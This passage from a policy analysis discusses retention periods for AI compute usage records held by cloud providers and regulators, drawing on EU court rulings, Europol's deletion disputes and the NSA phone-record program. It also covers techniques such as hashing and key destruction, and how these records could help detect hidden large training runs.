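Civil liberties groups reply that companies already keep much data for their own purposes, and that authorities can now have it preserved quickly, even across borders. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, European Digital Rights considers this sufficient without any retention duty. The argument is weak for IP addresses, since a provider may have no business reason to keep them. It is stronger for usage records of rented chips, which the provider needs at least until the customer has paid.

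The concern about impunity is also less serious here, because a training run costing $160 million leaves contracts, payments, chip deliveries and electricity bills.

Officials can order a provider to keep a customer's records only if they know which customer to name. Such orders can therefore replace long retention for runs that developers report to the Commission, but for hidden runs the provider has to keep some records without an order.

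### Fingerprints of deleted records

A provider can delete a detailed record and still recognize a true copy of it later if it keeps a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string.

At the end of each day, the provider sends the customer a copy of that day's usage records and computes the copy's hash. When the retention period ends, the provider deletes the records but keeps the 32-byte hash. If a dispute arises two years later, the customer can give its copy to the investigator, who can hash it again. If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the file the provider held. Because each day has its own hash, the customer can show one day's records without revealing the rest.

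This would help a developer prove that its chips stood idle for three weeks while engineers set up the cluster, but if the claim were false, the developer's copies would be likely to disappear. A law could let officials rely on the provider's totals unless the customer produced matching records that contradicted them. Honest customers would then have a reason to keep their copies, and losing the copies would not help dishonest ones.

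A hash can prove that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that the file was accurate. A provider helping a customer to hide a run could replace both the file and the hash, so providers should send each hash to the regulator on the day they compute it.

Short files also create a privacy problem. If a file shows only whether the researcher's single chip was on or off in each hour of the day, there are about 17 million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches the stored hash. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random number to the file before hashing it and then delete its copy of that number, so that only the customer's copy of the file still contains it.

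### Deleting data by destroying keys

Deleting a record from the main system does not remove it from backups, where copies may survive for months. A provider can address this by encrypting the records before it stores them anywhere. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups.

Each encryption key must cover only records that are due for deletion at the same time. If one key covers all of a customer's records, the provider cannot delete January's records without also deleting February's. With one key per customer per day, the provider can delete each day's records on schedule and comply with a preservation order by keeping only the keys for the days it covers. A provider with 100,000 customers and 90 days of hourly records would need 9 million keys, which would take up about 300 megabytes.

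Destroying the encryption keys fails to protect expired records if someone has copied a key or saved the decrypted records elsewhere, or if someone later breaks the encryption. It also does little against a thief who logs in with a stolen password before the records expire, as happened at AT&T, because the system still decrypts them for anyone with a valid login.

A provider cannot prove that it has deleted a record, because it cannot prove that no other copy exists. The closest substitute is a tamper-resistant device that creates the encryption keys, never releases them, and signs a statement when it destroys one. The statement is good evidence that the key was destroyed, but it doesn't cover data an employee exported beforehand, so a regulator would still have to inspect the system. Germany's federal government expects its telecom regulator to need 26 more staff to check about 3,000 companies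 roughly every two years.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below combines these tools. Its periods are an illustration, and no law prescribes them.

| Record | Customers | Retention period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly usage records | All | 90 days | Creation of each entry |
| Daily totals by chip type and data center | All | 13 months | The day they describe |
| Month-end readings of the running total | Those that pass 10^25 FLOP within 13 months | 3 years | Date of the reading |
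| Identity records | All | Life of the account plus 2 years | Closing of the account |

The schedule does not require providers to keep access logs, because a general duty to keep them would probably be unlawful. Providers would delete the logs when they no longer needed them for security, unless a preservation order applied. When a customer passes the threshold, the provider uses the daily totals to calculate the month-end readings for the previous 13 months.

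Suppose the 88-day run of just over 10^26 FLOP began on March 3 and ended on May 30. It passed 10^25 on its ninth day, so the longer period applies. The next table shows what an official would find after different delays, assuming the account is still open.

| Record | Asked after 30 days | Asked after 300 days | Asked after 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly usage records | Last 60 days of the run | Nothing | Nothing |
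| Daily totals | Whole run | Whole run | Nothing |
| Month-end readings | Whole run | Whole run | Whole run |
| Identity records | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Computation the official can prove | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, plus any other use in those months |

After 300 days the official still has all the run's daily totals, but the first is 388 days old and will be deleted about a week later. With a uniform one-year retention period, the official would have found only 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. After 400 days the last daily total has been gone for a few days, and only the month-end readings remain. From these the official can tell who used 10^26 FLOP between the beginning of March and the end of May, and in which data center, but not which day the run began or whether the chips worked without a break. If the developer says that it was serving customers and not training a model,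 the official will need the developer's own records or other evidence to check.

The month-end readings cover the whole run until about 33 months after it ended. After a nine-month run, the daily totals would be complete for only about four months, but the month-end readings would be complete for more than two years.

The schedule has one gap, which appears if the developer closes its account when the run ends. The provider deletes the developer's identity records after two years but keeps the readings for longer. For several months it would have proof of a very large run but couldn't name the customer, unless it still had an invoice. The provider should therefore keep identity records for customers above the threshold at least as long as the readings.

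Under the schedule, a thief would find about 2,600 entries for each type of chip at each site, even for a customer above the threshold, compared with about 26,000 under a uniform rule that kept hourly records for three years. Most of the 2,600 would be less than three months old.

### The schedule and the EU court's demands

The schedule meets some of the CJEU's demands better than the 2006 directive did. It sets a different period for each kind of record, and destroying the keys would help make deletion irreversible. The provider could store names apart from usage records and link them only through a customer code, as watertight separation requires. A law would also have to specify who may see the records and require providers to keep the personal data in the EU.

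The schedule's weakest point is that it covers all customers, including the researcher with one H100. The CJEU has repeatedly held that short retention periods and good security do not make up for unnecessary breadth. The schedule would be easier to defend if providers had to keep hourly and daily records only for customers renting at least a certain number of chips at one time. A threshold of 100 chips, for example, would exclude the researcher but still cover the 5,000-chip company if it divided its chips among 20 accounts. For customers below the threshold, providers would keep only identity records and what they needed for billing.

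Preservation orders need limits too. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, French law appears to let authorities freeze data that companies kept for national security and then use it to investigate crime, although the CJEU has ruled out using retained data for an aim less important than the one that justified keeping it. A compute law would have to state from the start that officials may use the records to supervise AI developers, because a later freeze could not add that purpose.

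The retention periods would be the hardest part to justify. Thirteen months is just long enough to cover a three-month training run that an official discovers 300 days after it ends, but nobody has shown that 300 days is typical. The German police know how many more cases each extra week of retention would have helped them trace, and critics still call three months arbitrary. No comparable figures exist for training runs. Legislators could begin to gather them by requiring officials to note the age of the records each time they requested them, and could give the law an expiry date so that parliament had to review the results.

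## How long agencies should keep the records they receive

When an agency obtains a provider's usage records, the provider's deletion schedule does not cover the agency's copy. If the provider destroys the encryption key for its January records, the copy an agency downloaded in February remains readable. The agency's copy therefore needs its own time limit, whatever rules govern the provider's storage and the agency's right to request records.

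The copy also creates risks that the original does not. A provider knows only its own customers, but an agency that receives reports from twenty providers can compare the reports and combine them with customs, tax or visa files. This would let it catch a developer who splits a training run across providers, but it could also reveal things about a company or an engineer that no provider knew. A thief who broke into the agency would get the records of every provider's largest customers at once. Officials can also use a file they already have for a new purpose without asking any company.

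The telecom rulings give limited guidance on how long agencies should keep records, because in those cases companies held the records. The closest model is the EU court's case law on air passenger data, which governments store themselves.

### The two-stage rule for air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit checks every passenger against police databases and preset risk criteria. It keeps the data for five years but masks names and other identifying details after six months.

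The CJEU had ruled on a similar scheme in July 2017, in Opinion 1/15. A draft EU agreement with Canada would have let the authorities there keep all passengers' data for five years. The Court accepted storage while visitors were in the country. Once they had left without giving any sign of being a risk, it saw no connection between their data and the fight against terrorism and serious crime. Canada could keep passengers' data for five years only if it had objective evidence that they might be a risk.

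The Belgian group Ligue des droits humains then challenged Belgium's version of the EU scheme. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive but read it narrowly. During the first six months, the unit may keep everyone's data, because the purpose is to find people whom nobody yet suspects. For the rest of the five years, it may keep data only on passengers for whom the checks or other circumstances have produced "objective material" suggesting a risk, such as a database match that an official has verified. The Court reasoned that keeping data longer makes the interference more serious, and that a large permanent archive carries an inherent risk of abuse.

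The Court lets agencies keep data on every passenger for six months, which is more than it allows for phone records in ordinary crime-fighting. One likely reason is that the unit checks each passenger when the data arrive, so the data have a definite use in that first period. The Court also limited who the scheme covers. For flights within the EU, a state without a genuine terrorist threat may collect data only on selected routes, travel patterns or airports.

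The judgment also bars states from putting passenger data in a single database that officials can consult for other purposes, and from using the data for general monitoring by intelligence services. Before investigators can look up a passenger later, a court or independent body must normally approve the request, even within the first six months. The passenger unit cannot give that approval because it is too close to the police.

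### The same rule for compute reports

No court has applied this rule to compute reports, and the two kinds of record have different purposes. Agencies use passenger data to fight terrorism and serious crime, but they would use compute reports mostly to supervise AI developers, an aim whose importance the Court has not ranked. Since the Charter gives company totals little protection, it probably requires something like the second stage only for personal data, such as directors' passport copies and engineers' logins. An agency might still apply one rule to the whole file, because sorting it would take more work than deleting it.

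Suppose the invented company starts its 90-day rental of 5,000 H100s on January 1, 2027, and the provider reports its usage to the agency early each month. The company passes 10^25 FLOP on February 27, so the early March report shows it just above the threshold. If all that computation went into one model, the developer would have to notify the European Commission by about March 13. If the notification agrees with the provider's figures, the agency can delete the reports when their six months are over. If there is no notification, the agency has an objective reason to keep them longer and ask the company for an explanation. The report on January's usage, received in early February, would expire in early August, so officials would have more than four months to decide whether to open a case.

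The six-month period suits passengers better than training runs because a flight is a single event. An agency that deletes each monthly report after six months has about 182 days of usage on file at any time. Under the earlier assumptions, a customer passes the EU threshold within those 182 days only if it uses at least this many H100s:

10^25 ÷ (182 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 1,600 chips

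A developer with 1,100 chips would need almost nine months to reach 10^25, and the agency would have deleted the first reports by then. The agency could solve this by keeping a running total for each company after it deletes the monthly reports. It would keep these totals even for companies it had no reason to suspect, which the passenger rulings would not allow for data about people.

### Europol and the six-month limit

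Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, has been through a long dispute about a rule of this kind. Its governing law allowed it to process data only about people with an established link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses. National police forces send Europol datasets too large to check for such links on arrival, and it kept some of them for years.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020. Europol moved the data to a separate, secure environment, which reduced the risk but did not make the storage lawful. According to *EDPS orders Europol to erase data concerning individuals with no established link* (2022), the supervisor then sent Europol a deletion order on January 3, 2022. Europol had to sort each new dataset within six months and erase anything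 still unsorted by then. It had twelve months for the backlog. The supervisor considered six months enough to extract what investigators needed, and warned that people in the files could otherwise be wrongly linked to crime across the EU.

IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) reports Europol's objection that the EDPS order would affect its ability to analyze large, complex datasets for national police. EU Home Affairs Commissioner Ylva Johansson called the potential risk "huge."

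Lawmakers changed the rules before the twelve months were over. *Regulation (EU) 2022/991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which took effect that June, gave Europol 18 months to sort data, extendable to three years. According to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, member states and two EU prosecution bodies could also tell Europol that they wanted the new rules to apply to data it already held, and Europol could then keep using that data. Luxembourg said on record that it deplored the long periods for unsorted data.

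The supervisor sued to annul these transitional provisions. Wahl (2023), in *General Court*, reports that the EU's lower court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023. One reason, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), was that the provisions left Europol some discretion, so they did not affect the supervisor automatically. eucrim reports that in May 2025 an advocate general in the appeal concluded that the supervisor did have the right to sue. This dispute is about who may go to court, and does not settle whether lawmakers could let an agency keep data that a supervisor had ordered it to delete.

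The episode shows that a deadline for deleting an archive is hard to enforce once investigators depend on it, so a compute law should set the limit before the first report arrives.

A new law may loosen Europol's limits further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated June 24, would require Europol to distinguish suspects, witnesses and others only "where applicable and as far as possible." Europol could process data on people outside those categories if relevant and necessary for its work. It would have to keep the data separate where possible, inform its data protection officer, and delete the data once they had served their purpose.

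Under the 2022 order, Europol had six months to establish whether a person was linked to crime, while the proposal would give it six months to decide whether data were relevant to its tasks. Relevance would be easier to establish, and Europol could then keep the data. It would have to review at least every three years whether it still needed them, and record its reasons for keeping them. If it made no decision to keep the data, they would be deleted automatically, but the proposal does not limit the number of renewals.

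The European Commission argues that large unsorted datasets are now normal in police work, and that a person's relevance may become clear only gradually. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, answers in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (September 2026) that the change would let Europol go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation. It also reports claims by former Europol officials that the agency has run "shadow systems" outside its main one for years. If that is true, a deletion rule for the main system would not have covered the data in the others.

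One clause in the proposal would require a police force that deletes data it has sent to Europol to inform Europol, which would then have to delete its own copy unless it knew more than the sender and could justify keeping the data. A compute law could adopt the same rule for preserved logins and other sensitive records. The rule would work badly for routine reports, because an agency might have to delete a developer's records simply because the provider had deleted its own on its ordinary schedule.

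### The US archive of phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) kept a much larger archive. From 2006, a secret US court ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls, but not the content of the calls. The NSA had to destroy each record within five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, but the results could include numbers up to three contacts away.

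In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 contacts, one search could return the records of about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). The NSA copied the results into a second store, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again. At about 300 starting numbers a year, the store could contain records on more than 120 million numbers. A retention limit for compute reports would likewise have to cover the extracts and spreadsheets that officials make from them.

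The board voted three to two to recommend ending the program. The majority thought the law did not authorize it, and found no counterterrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. All five members supported cutting the retention period from five years to three in the meantime, one of several privacy safeguards the government could adopt without new legislation. The board found no pattern of deliberate abuse, but it thought the danger was real because US agencies had misused personal information in the past, so by its reasoning keeping fewer records is safer even if officials are behaving well.

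The five-year limit soon conflicted with lawsuits over the program, because the groups suing wanted the records as evidence. In March 2014, the secret court at first refused to let the government keep them longer. It reversed its decision within days, after a federal court in California ordered the government to preserve them. The NSA could keep the old records for the lawsuits but not search them for intelligence.

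Congress ended the bulk program in 2015. Phone companies then kept their own records, and the NSA requested those connected to particular targets. It still received about 534 million records in 2017 under orders that named 40 targets. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained this way since 2015, because companies had sent some that the agency had no authority to receive and it could not separate those from the rest.

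An agency can avoid that outcome by labeling every compute report with the provider, the date and the legal basis for the request. If a provider sends the wrong customer's file, officials can then remove that file and everything they derived from it. The Europol proposal contains a similar duty to keep the source of personal data traceable.

### What binds the export bureau and the AI Office today

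Neither of the two agencies most likely to receive compute records is known to have published a retention period specifically for them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security would get such records mainly through license applications, investigations and requests to companies. The 2018 export control statute generally bars it from making license applications and related information public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that disclosure is in the national interest. This restriction protects trade secrets but does not require the bureau to delete the records.

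Federal records law makes early deletion difficult. A US agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and it must treat records without a schedule as permanent. Deleting a cleared company's usage records after six months would therefore require its own approved schedule or a statute. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary, but it mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents, so it would not help a 5,000-chip company and would do little for a French researcher.

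The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 78 of the act requires the authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need them for the purpose for which they obtained them. Article 78 is closer to a retention rule than anything in US export law, and it covers companies' data as well as people's.

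But Article 78 sets no number of months, and the AI Office decides when it has finished with a file. Europol's law also restricted what it could keep, yet Europol held datasets for years until a supervisor set a date for deleting them. The same supervisor oversees how the AI Office handles personal data and could order deletion there too, but it has no power over records of a company's chip-hours that identify no one.

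### Keeping records only while a case is open

These systems differ most in what an agency has to show before it can keep a record past the first period.

| Records | First period | What allows longer keeping | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data, after the 2022 ruling | 6 months | Objective signs that the passenger poses a risk | 5 years |
| Europol, under the 2022 order | 6 months | A link between the person and crime | No fixed limit; regular reviews |
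| Europol, under the 2026 proposal | 6 months | Relevance to Europol's tasks | No fixed limit; review at least every 3 years |
| NSA bulk phone records | 5 years | A court order to preserve evidence | As long as the litigation required |

There are good arguments for letting an agency keep records for more than six months. Inquiries are slow, particularly across borders, and an official may recognize a pattern only after seeing reports from several providers. Suppose a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP among eleven providers, using accounts held by shell companies. The agency could add up the reports within weeks if it knew that all the accounts had one owner, but it might learn this only a year later, when a former employee named the shell companies.

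Once officials have opened a case, they can keep its records until it ends. The shell companies are a harder problem because nobody had a reason to keep their reports. The agency would have to go back to the providers for the records, which works only if the providers' retention periods are longer than the agency's. Under the illustrative provider schedule, the eleven providers would still have most or all of their daily totals a year later. After two years they would have no usage records left, because each shell company stayed below 10^25 FLOP. If providers had no retention duty, as now, the case for letting the agency keep company totals for longer would be much stronger.

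A company that the agency accuses may also need the records. If officials kept only the reports that supported their suspicion, the company could not show that another customer had used the chips or that the agency had counted a rental twice. The 2022 Europol law lets Europol keep investigation data while court proceedings continue, so that judges can trace how it reached its conclusions. The 2026 proposal would forbid erasing personal data that someone needs as proof or for a legal claim.

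Agencies could meet these needs by deleting every report six months after it arrives unless an official has recorded an open case. The official's entry would name the customer, state the facts that justify keeping the records, and set a date for the next review. It would cover all the reports on that customer, including those that point to innocence. The case would stay open through any appeal, and a company could ask the agency to preserve records the company needed for its defense. If nobody renewed the entry by the review date, the system would delete the records automatically.

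A six-month limit would make the archive much smaller than a five-year rule would. Suppose 200 customers are big enough for monthly reports, or 2,400 reports a year. The agency would hold 12,000 reports under the five-year rule and about 1,200 under the six-month limit. Five cases that each stayed open for two years would add about 120 to the smaller total.

An agency could easily get around the rule by opening a case on every customer. Each case should therefore rest on something particular to the customer, such as a missing notification or two sets of figures that disagree, and not on a general belief that old reports may prove useful. An independent body could approve any extension beyond the first year, and the agency could publish how many cases it had open and for how long. If it had cases open on 150 of its 200 customers, parliament would know that it was applying the exception to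 most of them.

When a case closes without action, the agency would delete the reports and its own extracts, and tell any other authority that had received a copy to do the same. It could keep a short note, without the usage figures, saying that it had checked the company and when it closed the case.
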